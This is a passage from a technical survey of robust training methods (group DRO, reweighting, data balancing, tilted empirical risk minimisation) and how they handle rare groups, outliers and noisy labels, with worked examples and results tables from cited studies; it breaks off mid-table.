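An L2 penalty restored part of the effect because it keeps the parameters small. In the two-example classifier, a penalty that held $s$ at 5 would leave the boundary at 0.27. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not keep the parameters small and did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that the result then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights, and that there is no principle for choosing the strength. The formula for $b$ has the same problem, since it contains both $w$ and $s$.

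### Weights that change during training

Group DRO and tilting adjust the weights on training examples as the losses change, so results about fixed weights do not cover them. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change at every step.

Their argument for regression starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. Suppose it has three parameters and two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with right answers 5 and 7. Under squared loss, the first example moves only the first parameter and the second example only the second. The example weights affect how fast these parameters move, but if the training loss reaches zero, they end at 5 and 7, and the third parameter keeps its starting value. In general, every gradient step is a linear combination of the training inputs.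 If the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one point that fits all the answers from a given starting point, so training ends there under any weighting that brings the loss to zero.

For classification with a linear model, Zhai and colleagues show that training converges to the maximum-margin boundary if the training loss goes to zero, the direction of the parameters converges and no example's weight shrinks to zero. Tilted weights meet the last condition because they all approach $1/N$ as the losses vanish. CVaR may violate it because it gives easier examples no weight.

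The regression result held in a test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters. For very wide neural networks under squared loss, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network provably become identical as the width grows.

They also prove that a small penalty does not help. If a very wide network trained with the penalty still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ERM by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty therefore has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can matter, which matches what Sagawa and colleagues saw.

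The theorems assume that the model is either linear or a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model, and that training never stops early. Zhai and colleagues concede that results for such wide networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. The Waterbirds result, a gain of 17 points with a perfect fit, suggests that they sometimes fail to carry over. To answer the objection about early stopping, Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons from 2021 in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM on real applications even when training stopped early.

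### Group DRO as a weighted average

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, but Słowik and Bottou (2021) show in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* that it is close to ERM on a different mixture of the same groups. They prove that at any local minimum of group DRO, some weighted average of the group losses has zero gradient. If the losses are convex, that point is also the global minimum of the weighted average, so ERM would find the same model on data whose group proportions matched those weights.

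Without convexity, minimising the worst-case loss and minimising a weighted average with fixed weights can give different models. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-example case in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou reply that the usual algorithms for group DRO can only settle on solutions that also minimise a weighted average. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from choosing good weights.

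Conversely, a local minimum of any weighted average of the group losses is also a local minimum of group DRO, provided that a suitable allowance is subtracted from each group's loss. If each allowance equals the group's loss at that minimum, every adjusted loss is zero, and so is their maximum. A small change to the model could lower the maximum only by lowering every group's loss. That would also lower the weighted average, which is impossible at a local minimum. Any choice of weights therefore amounts to group DRO with certain allowances, and choosing the allowances means deciding which gaps between groups are acceptable.

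In an example with a linear classifier, ERM correctly classified 97% of the majority group and 58% of the minority group, while group DRO with equal allowances correctly classified 83% and 82%. Słowik and Bottou suggest setting each group's allowance to the best loss the model can reach on that group alone, similar to the excess loss in the PCA experiment. They add that DRO is pointless if those best losses are unacceptable. The builder then needs better data or a different model.

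### A failure without interpolation

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a separate problem with DRO that has no groups, and it remains even with unlimited data. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of losses that are all 0 or 1. For such losses the tilted loss is

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(1 + p\,(e^t - 1)\right)$$

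where $p$ is the error rate. A lower error rate always gives a lower tilted loss, so the tilt cannot change the ranking of two classifiers. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ turns error rates of 10% and 20% into 20% and 40%, which again keeps the order. Hu and colleagues prove the same for DRO with KL divergence, chi-square divergence and others of that family, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

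Training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, such as the log loss, and with such a loss the adversary does change the model. Hu and colleagues show that, for a classifier with two possible answers, the result matches ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, but the target is still the best classifier for the training distribution, so the model is not prepared for a different distribution.

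Their remedy, a version of group DRO with a limit on the weights, lets the adversary reweight only whole groups, such as classes. They compared the methods using linear models on eight datasets and measured the worst error rate over changes in the class proportions. DRO without groups did worse than ERM on five of the eight. With classes as groups, the worst error on a census dataset fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The method did not help on a satellite-image dataset.

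### Losses that keep the weights alive

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential shape of the usual losses makes weights fade, and that interpolation alone does not. They use a loss that falls like a power of the margin once the margin is large. In the two-example classifier, replace $e^{-\text{margin}}$ with $1/\text{margin}$. The total loss is $1/(sb) + w/(s(1-b))$, and the best boundary is

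$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{w}}$$

which is 0.24 for $w = 10$ at any steepness. A weight now rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so it keeps its effect however large the margins become.

For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues prove that the limit of training with such a loss depends on the weights. They also analyse two classes that are equally common in testing, but one is much larger in training. If the smaller class is weighted by the cube of the imbalance ratio, the error goes to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more when the imbalance is severe. A class with a tenth as many examples therefore gets a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

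When networks fitted all their training data, the weighted new loss gave up to 9 points higher test accuracy than the weighted log loss. One test used 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images, and the other used a 2% sample of CelebA with 33 images in its smallest group. On the cats and dogs, a competing loss reached 58.6% accuracy with its published range of settings. A wider search of settings raised its accuracy by about 10 points, to 2 points above the new loss.

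This repair works for fixed weights but not for a fixed tilt, because the tilted weights still become equal as the losses vanish.

### Cheaper rivals

If group DRO amounts to choosing good weights, a simpler way of choosing them might work as well. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with methods that balance the data. One samples every group equally often, and another discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They also tested *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which needs no group labels in training. It trains an ERM model briefly, then trains a second model with the training examples the first got wrong repeated many times.

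In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives the average number of points lost when Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
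| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 19.7 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 17.2 |
| Discarding to equal groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 14.9 |

On all the datasets except MultiNLI, group DRO and the two group-balancing methods are within a few points of each other. The best result on Waterbirds came from discarding more than 95% of the data and training on the remaining 224 images, 56 from each group. Across the four datasets, a pass through the training data typically took 5 minutes after discarding, compared with 39 for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the misleading words appear in only a small part of the data, discarding gained 1.3 points over ERM,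 while group DRO gained 10.4. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing so much data largely cancelled the benefit of balancing.

Discarding examples works without strong regularisation because it changes the training set, which can move the maximum-margin boundary, whereas reweighting cannot. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong penalties, equal sampling of groups lost 12 points on average and group DRO lost 10.3, but discarding lost only 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for maximum-margin classifiers, discarding lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, and these can determine the boundary.

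Liu and colleagues had reported a much larger gain from training twice. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1%, and over four datasets it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues found almost no gain on average, mainly because their ERM models were far better, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including ERM, so part of the earlier advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

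Liu and colleagues' method of training twice fixes the list of difficult examples once, while CVaR recomputes it at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 19% of the fixed list but only 1% to 10% of CVaR's. When Liu and colleagues instead updated their list every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1%. The tilted loss also recomputes its weights throughout training, so it may have the same weakness, though they did not test it.

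Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed another method that takes little compute in 2022. They retrain only the last layer of an ERM network, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute, on a small held-out dataset in which all groups are the same size. The idea is that ERM often learns the reliable features but gives the misleading ones too much influence. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the earlier layers on one part of the training data and the last layer on the other. The network has not memorised the second part, so its losses there still show which groups it performs badly on. Nguyen reports results that compare favourably with group DRO and training twice.

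### Are group labels still necessary?

Every method in the table needed group labels to reach its best result, even those that did not use them in training. The builder chooses the penalty, stopping point and other settings by checking accuracy on held-out data. Without group labels, the natural choice is the model with the best average accuracy, which tends to be one trained longer with a weaker penalty. When Liu and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy for training twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

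A small labelled set can be enough for choosing the settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with about 119 labelled images, but 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full set.

The ranking in the table dates from 2021 and comes from experiments on networks of that period, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Group DRO far outperformed ERM in the 2025 census comparison by Konti and colleagues, but they used a small network and did not test balancing, training twice or last-layer retraining, so their results do not update the ranking. The need for group labels is less likely to depend on the network, because choosing any model by average accuracy gives a small group little influence. Someone also has to decide which groups to label, which means suspecting the misleading feature before the model fails on it.

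## Can a negative tilt protect a model from outliers and wrong labels?

Giving high-loss examples extra weight makes a model worse when their losses come from slipped decimal points or wrong labels. A negative tilt gives high-loss examples less weight instead. How well this works depends on how quickly an example's influence on the model falls as its loss grows, and on whether the errors are consistent with one another.

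### How hard one example pulls

The breakdown point describes how many bad examples an estimate can withstand. For the effect of a small amount of contamination, we can use Frank Hampel's influence function, which is the change in the estimate from replacing a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with copies of one value $x$, divided by $\varepsilon$. The mean moves by $\varepsilon$ times its distance from $x$, so its influence is that distance, which can be arbitrarily large.

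For a prediction with squared loss, let the residual $r$ be the right answer minus the prediction. Under ERM, an example's pull on the fit is proportional to $r$. Tilting multiplies the pull by the weight $e^{t r^2}$, which gives

$$\text{pull} \;\propto\; r\,e^{\,t r^2}$$

With a negative tilt, a point's pull on the fit grows with its residual $r$ until $r = 1/\sqrt{2|t|}$, then fades towards zero. At $t = -2$, the peak is at $r = 0.5$. *Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model* (2025) uses the same property, that $x e^{-x^2}$ never exceeds a fixed value, to show that its estimator has bounded influence.

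The table compares this with other losses, leaving out constant factors.

| Residual | Squared | Absolute | Huber | Trimmed | Squared, $t = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Huber loss, which Peter Huber published in 1964, is quadratic up to a threshold (here 1) and linear beyond it, so an outlier's influence stays constant however large its error. Trimming drops the worst examples. The table uses a cutoff of 1, though in practice people usually drop a set share of the data. A negative tilt works like trimming, but it reduces the influence of bad examples gradually instead of removing them at a cutoff.

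Protection has a price when the data are clean. Suppose someone estimates the centre of a large normal sample with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the tilted estimate is the variance that the mean would have with only a fraction

$$\frac{(1-4t)^{3/2}}{(1-2t)^3}$$

of the observations. At $t = -0.05$ the fraction is 99%, and at $t = -2$ it is 22%, because most ordinary points then lie beyond the peak of the pull. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a tilt of −2 would waste almost nothing. So $t$ has to suit the spread of the good data, which nobody knows for certain before fitting a model.

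### A true minimum and a false one

Fitting a single number to the four measurements −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 10 by minimising average squared loss gives their mean, 2.5, which is far from all four. At $t = -2$, the tilted loss is about 0.15 at an estimate of 0 and about 0.69 at an estimate of 10. At 0, three of the exponentials are close to 1 and the fourth is practically zero, so their average is 0.74, and $-\frac{1}{2}\log 0.74$ is about 0.15. At 10, only one exponential is close to 1, so the average is about 0.25, and $-\frac{1}{2}\log 0.25$ is about 0.69.

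Both estimates are local minima. The one at 0 has the lower loss, and gradient descent starting from the mean, 2.5, finds it. At 2.5 the weights on the four measurements are 0.09, 0.25, 0.66 and less than one part in $10^{43}$, so each step moves the estimate towards the three measurements that agree. Descent from any starting point above about 5.05 ends at 10 instead.

The squared loss has a single minimum, so the starting point does not affect the solution, but under a negative tilt it can. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes that characterising an estimator's breakdown is much harder when its loss is not convex.

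### When the bad examples agree

Suppose $m$ bad measurements all have the same value, far from the good ones. At that value the exponentials add up to about $m$. At the best fit to the good data they add up to

$$S = \sum_{\text{good } i} e^{\,t r_i^2}$$

and the larger total has the lower tilted loss. Each term of $S$ is at most 1, so the good data need a majority, and they need a larger one if they are spread out.

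Suppose the good measurements are −1, 0 and 1, and two bad ones are both 10. At $t = -2$, $S$ is 1.27, which is less than the number of bad measurements, so the estimate with the lowest tilted loss is 10, although only 40% of the data are bad. At $t = -0.5$, $S$ is 2.21 and the best estimate is 0. A weaker tilt thus resists a distant cluster better, but it lets moderate errors influence the estimate more.

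Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Variable Selection With Exponential Squared Loss*, studied the loss $1 - e^{-r^2/\gamma}$, which corresponds to a tilt of $-1/\gamma$. They show that their estimators can reach a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2019) combined the Huber loss for small residuals with exponential tails for large ones. They chose the tuning parameters from the data and kept the breakdown point of 1/2 while using clean data more efficiently.

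Li and colleagues found the same vulnerability to bad examples that share a pattern. In a regression on artificial two-dimensional data, TERM at $t = -2$ recovered the clean pattern even when 80% of the points were random noise. When the bad points followed a consistent pattern instead, TERM had a high error on the clean points at both 40% and 80% corruption. Someone who plants false data on purpose would choose such a pattern, and a faulty instrument that always adds the same offset would produce one.

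### Outliers in regression

The constant pull of the absolute and Huber losses protects an average but not a fitted line, because an example's pull on the slope is also multiplied by its input. Suppose 99 examples have input 1 and answer 0, one bad example has input 1,000 and answer 1,000, and we fit a line through the origin with slope $\beta$. The total absolute loss is $99|\beta| + 1000|1-\beta|$, which is lowest at $\beta = 1$, so the bad example sets the slope. At $t = -2$, the tilted loss is 0.005 for a slope of 0 and 0.97 for a slope of 1, so it favours the slope that fits the 99 good examples.

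*High-dimensional outlier detection and variable selection via adaptive weighted mean regression* (2023) gives a breakdown point of $1/n$ for a penalised regression with the Huber loss, where $n$ is the number of examples, so a single bad example can make its estimates arbitrarily wrong. The exponential squared loss bounds the influence of outliers in both the inputs and the answers.

Li and colleagues tested this case with 100 training examples of house prices. They corrupted 5% of the examples by multiplying the inputs by 100 and the prices by 10,000. The root mean squared error on clean test data was 239 for ERM, 139 for the absolute loss and 163 for the Huber loss. TERM had an error of 0.75, slightly below the 0.77 of ERM trained without the corrupted examples.

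The main regression test used 411 features to predict the biological activity of 4,085 chemical compounds, after replacing the answers for some of the training compounds with random numbers. CRR is a method designed for regression with corrupted answers.

| Typical error on clean test data | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute loss | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
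| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| CRR | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| TERM, $t = -2$ | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| ERM on the clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

With 20% noise, any of the robust methods works well enough. With 80% noise, only TERM stays near the result for clean data, though its error is still 60% higher. TERM can work when most answers are wrong because the wrong answers are random. No single line fits many of them closely, but one line fits the correct fifth. The breakdown point's limit of 1/2 doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the worst possible corruption.

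Mai (2025), in *Exponential Lasso*, ran a more systematic comparison, using simulated data with 300 examples and 500 variables, of which only 10 mattered. Every method was a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the methods differed only in their loss. Besides the losses above, Mai included one based on the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, under which an outlier's pull also fades as its error grows, but more slowly. The table shows the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

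| Loss | No outliers | 10% outliers | 20% outliers | 30% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.31 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Absolute | 0.44 | 1.57 | 2.67 | 4.44 |
| Huber | 0.39 | 1.57 | 2.63 | 4.47 |
| Student | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| Exponential | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Once 10% of the answers were outliers, the squared loss did no better than a model with all coefficients set to zero, which would score 10. The two losses whose pull fades did much better than the two whose pull stays constant, but they were worse at selecting the relevant variables. With 30% outliers, about 79% of the variables that the exponential loss selected were irrelevant, compared with 11% for the Huber loss.

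Mai's setting corresponds to a tilt of −0.05, much weaker than the −2 that Li and colleagues used throughout. They reported that their error changed by only 0.08 on average across the tilts they tried. Mai found the error much more sensitive to the tilt. With normal noise and no outliers, moving from the equivalent of $t = -0.05$ to $t = -0.5$ raised the error from 0.24 to 3.62. That test had only 100 examples for 120 variables, so it had little information to spare, whereas the compounds data had about ten examples per feature. Mai also tripled the noise while keeping the tilt fixed. The exponential loss then had an error of 3.49, worse than the 2.95 of the ordinary squared loss, as expected when a tilt down-weights normal variation as if it were corruption.

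### Wrong labels

In classification, the corrupted part of an example is usually its label. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, distinguish symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, from asymmetric noise, in which the error rate depends on the true class (for example, trucks labelled as cars). In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error differs from one example to the next. Asymmetric and instance-dependent noise are closer to how people make mistakes.

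Some losses are immune to symmetric noise in theory. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label in the data, and use the loss $1 - p$, which is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Added up over all $K$ possible labels, this loss always comes to $K - 1$. If a fraction $\eta$ of labels are wrong, the expected loss on an example whose loss with the true label is $L$ is therefore

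$$(1-\eta)L + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\,(K - 1 - L) = \eta + \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)L$$

The noise shifts and shrinks the loss, but the same model has the lowest expected loss as long as the factor in front of $L$ is positive. With ten classes, the factor stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong.

The log loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. With a negative tilt $t$, the exponential $e^{-t \log p}$ equals $p^{|t|}$, so minimising the tilted loss selects the same model as minimising the average of $1 - p^{|t|}$. Up to a constant factor, this loss is generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for noisy labels, with exponents up to 1. A tilt of −1 gives $1 - p$.

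If 28% of the labels for some kind of image are right and each of nine wrong classes has 8%, a model minimises the log loss by predicting those same percentages. With a tilt of $t = -0.5$, the optimal probability for the true class rises to 58%, and at $t = -1$ and below it is 100%. But when $t$ is below −1, putting all the probability on any one of the ten classes is a local minimum, so a model that settles on a wrong class early may stay there.

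Even the log loss gives the true class the highest probability in this example. In practice, though, large networks can memorise individual wrong labels. Hu and Ma describe two phases of training. At first the correct labels dominate and the network learns the real pattern, and later it begins to fit the wrong labels. GCE learned quickly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but in several noise settings its accuracy later levelled off or fell. A negative tilt cannot undo memorisation, because once the network has fitted a wrong label, that example has a low loss and gets as much weight as a correctly labelled one.

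The loss $1 - p$ avoids much of this but is hard to train. Its gradient is the log loss gradient multiplied by $p$, so examples the network has not begun to learn have little effect on training. To address this, Li and colleagues started training at $t = 0$ and steadily lowered the tilt to −2, so that the network began with something close to ERM.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with random labels assigned to a share of the training images. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) used the best of three exponents at each noise level.

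| Accuracy on clean test images | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.775 | 0.719 | 0.284 |
| GCE | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.433 |
| TERM | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.455 |
| ERM on the clean examples only | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

At 80% noise, TERM's accuracy came close to the 0.461 of MentorNet-DD, which learned from 5,000 correctly labelled images. But it was far below the 0.792 achievable with only the clean fifth of the data, so the tilt recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the noise. Because GCE and TERM belong to the same family, the small gap between them probably reflects the larger exponent and the gradual schedule more than a difference in principle. These experiments date from the early 2020s and used only random noise.

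Hu and Ma suspect that images of the same class with different wrong labels share the misleading features that a network overfits. Their loss therefore adds a term that compares the probability of the given label with that of each other class in turn. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, the combined loss beat either part alone.

### Unreliable annotators

When the data record who supplied each label, the tilt can be applied to annotators instead of single examples. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 always gave the right label and 80 chose labels at random. They tilted the average loss of each annotator with $t = -2$. Accuracy was 0.825, as high as when they trained only on the 20 reliable annotators' labels. An earlier method, which requires training the model twice, had a reported accuracy of 0.777 in the same set-up.

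This works so well because a random annotator's average loss is much higher than a reliable one's. As a rough calculation, suppose the model gives 70% probability to the true class and splits the rest evenly. The average log loss is then 0.36 for a reliable annotator and about 3.10 for a random one. At $t = -2$ a random annotator gets 0.4% of the weight of a reliable one, and all 80 random annotators together get under 2% of the total. A difficult image that a reliable annotator labelled correctly keeps its full weight, because that annotator's average loss is low. Tilting by example would reduce its weight along with that of the mislabelled images.

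In a second test, four annotators gave random labels to 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of their images, and a fifth annotator gave every image a wrong label. Training with TERM gave higher accuracy than leaving out the worst one or two annotators, and nearly matched training on all the clean labels.

### Data that arrive one at a time

Some systems update a model on each new example and then discard the example. The tilted loss of a single example is $\frac{1}{t}\log e^{tf} = f$, so the tilt disappears and TERM becomes ERM. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) restores the tilt by dropping the logarithm and minimising $\frac{1}{t}e^{tf}$. This multiplies each example's gradient by $e^{tf}$, which depends only on that example's loss.

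In their first test, 90% of the points lay near the line $y = 0.52x - 2$ and 10% near a parallel line four units higher. The ERM solution is a line 0.4 units too high, and ERM's estimate kept moving back and forth. At $t = -0.5$, a point on the upper line gets a weight of about 0.0003 once the model fits the lower one. The estimate then settled close to the true line with all three training algorithms tested.

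The second test was a classification task in which the model had to find the rare 10% of points. At $t = 0.2$ it found more of them but raised more false alarms. At $t = -0.2$ it raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the rare points. The sign is harder to choose when a dataset has both rare groups and wrong labels.

Both tests used artificial data with only a few parameters to learn, and the comparison was with ERM, not with the Huber loss or other robust methods. The online version also drops the logarithm, so its weights are no longer rescaled to add up to 1. In the four-point example, gradient descent on the ordinary tilted loss moves the estimate quickly from 2.5 towards 0. Without the logarithm, the average gradient at 2.5 is about 270,000 times smaller, so the estimate would barely move. An online model with a strong negative tilt therefore needs a good starting point,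 or a tilt that starts near zero. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2025), Aminian, Asadi and colleagues prove guarantees for negative tilts under noisy outliers, but for the ordinary tilted loss, which keeps the logarithm.

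## What happens when rare groups and wrong labels occur together?

On the Waterbirds data, a network that judges mainly by the background will classify the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds. It will give the same answer for a landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 1% for an image of each kind, both images have a log loss of 4.6. If 2% of the 3,498 landbirds on land had this wrong label, there would be 70 mislabelled images, more than the 56 rare images that the network should learn.

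The tilted loss, CVaR, chi-square DRO and focal loss all set the weights from the losses alone, so at any setting they treat a mislabelled image and a correctly labelled waterbird on land alike if the two have the same loss. Large weights on such images train the network on the wrong labels, while small weights leave it poorly trained on waterbirds on land. To distinguish the two, a method needs other information, such as group labels, the identity of the annotators or an assumption about how the errors arise.

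This argument assumes that rare examples and wrong labels have similar losses, and that the rare examples are worth fitting. It also assumes that a method can only control how much weight each example gets.

### Do the losses overlap?

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, plotted the losses on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes and wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples from rare classes tended to have large losses, much like mislabelled examples from common classes. They also tested INCV, which tries to find and drop mislabelled examples. Only 19.2% of the examples it dropped were mislabelled, and 29.8% of the rare-class examples it kept were mislabelled. The test was hard because the rare classes were also the noisy ones.

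The losses of rare and mislabelled examples may overlap only partly, though. If most mislabelled examples had losses near 5 and most rare ones had losses near 2, a rule could increase an example's weight with its loss up to 3 and ignore examples above that. Such a rule would favour most of the rare examples and exclude most of the mislabelled ones using only their losses.

### Why rare examples are worth fitting

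Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. If a dataset of $n$ examples contains a single member of a subpopulation, a model may get that subpopulation right only by memorising the example's label. Memorising gains roughly $1/n$ in accuracy if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, but a negligible amount if it is far rarer. A learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so it has to memorise the label in both cases to get close to the best possible accuracy.

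Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. A strong negative tilt risks this extra error because it can leave such examples unfitted.

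The same theory treats many wrong labels differently, because memorising one can do harm when many similar, correctly labelled examples show what the label should be. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, calls mislabelled examples and useful rare ones statistically indistinguishable during training. Feldman's claim is narrower, because it covers only examples with no similar ones in the data. The extra information needed to tell the two apart may therefore already be in the inputs. But which examples count as similar depends on the features the model uses. A network that relies on the background would treat a waterbird on land as similar to thousands of examples labelled "landbird", so its correct label could look wrong.

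### Can training history tell them apart?

Maini, Garg and colleagues (*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, 2022) split the data in half, trained a network on the first half until it fitted every example, and then continued training it on only the second half. They recorded when the network forgot each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half contained many similar examples with correct labels, and it forgot rare examples slowly, because little in the second half contradicted them.

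On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the new method ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspect than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Two simpler scores came from ordinary training. Counting how often the network forgot an example achieved only 58%. The network's average confidence in the given label did about as well as the new method on CIFAR-10, at 95%, but fell to 79% on another image dataset, where the new method reached 93%.

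Most correctly labelled examples in these datasets are ordinary, so the scores are weak evidence about rare ones. A separate test with subgroups of 32 to 500 images is more encouraging, because forgetting time hardly depended on subgroup size. But when Maini and colleagues combined rare examples and wrong labels in artificial data, they put the wrong labels only in common groups.

Another of their tests points to a more serious problem. They trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, and the examples it forgot first included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. These examples are correctly labelled but break a misleading pattern, like waterbirds on land. Using early forgetting to remove wrongly labelled examples would remove these too.

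*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses a different signal, whether the network's predictions match the given label during training. For mislabelled images the predictions mostly differed from the label throughout, while for difficult but correctly labelled images they alternated between matching and differing. This could fail in the same way, since a network that relies on the background may misclassify a waterbird on land for most of its training.

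### How much do group labels help?

Comparing average losses across groups works despite wrong labels if every group has a similar share of them. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the labels wrong in one of the large groups. The group with wrong labels always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained on it alone and ignored the small group. In practice, wrong labels may be concentrated in the rare groups, and *CARE* (2026) describes higher error rates as typical of rare classes.

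Information about which labels to trust helps more directly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully checked set with group labels to weight the remaining data. Almost all mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero, and most correctly labelled ones got more weight than majority examples. Knowing who labelled each example can also help identify bad labels when some annotators are much less reliable than others, but not when all of them confuse the same two classes.

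### Two tilts at once

Li and colleagues combine a negative tilt $\tau$ within each group and a positive tilt $t$ across groups. For a group $g$ with $|g|$ examples, the objective is

$$J(t,\tau) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g |g|\,e^{\,t R_g(\tau)}\right), \qquad R_g(\tau) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} e^{\,\tau f_i}\right)$$

An example's weight is its group's weight multiplied by its own weight within the group. Suppose a common group has nine examples with a loss of 0.1 each and one mislabelled example with a loss of 3, and a rare group has two correctly labelled examples with a loss of 3 each.

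| Objective | Each ordinary example | Mislabelled example | Each rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One tilt, $t = 1$ | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| One tilt, $t = -2$ | 0.111 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two tilts, $\tau = -2$, $t = 1$ | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.388 |

With two tilts, the mislabelled example and the rare ones have the same loss but very different weights, because the mislabelled one has an unusually high loss for its group. This depends on the choice of groups. If the groups in Waterbirds were just the two kinds of bird, the waterbirds on land would have the highest losses in their group, and the negative tilt would reduce their weight.

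Li and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of protein fragments labelled by whether an HIV enzyme cuts them, using the two classes as groups. They removed examples from the rarer class until the ratio was 1:20, then shuffled 30% of the labels. After shuffling, about 29% of the examples labelled as rare actually belong to the common class, while only about 1.4% of those labelled as common belong to the rare class. The table gives test accuracy.

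| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, 30% shuffled | Overall, 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.503 | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| DRO-style method (RobustRegRisk) | 0.622 | 0.051 | 0.792 |
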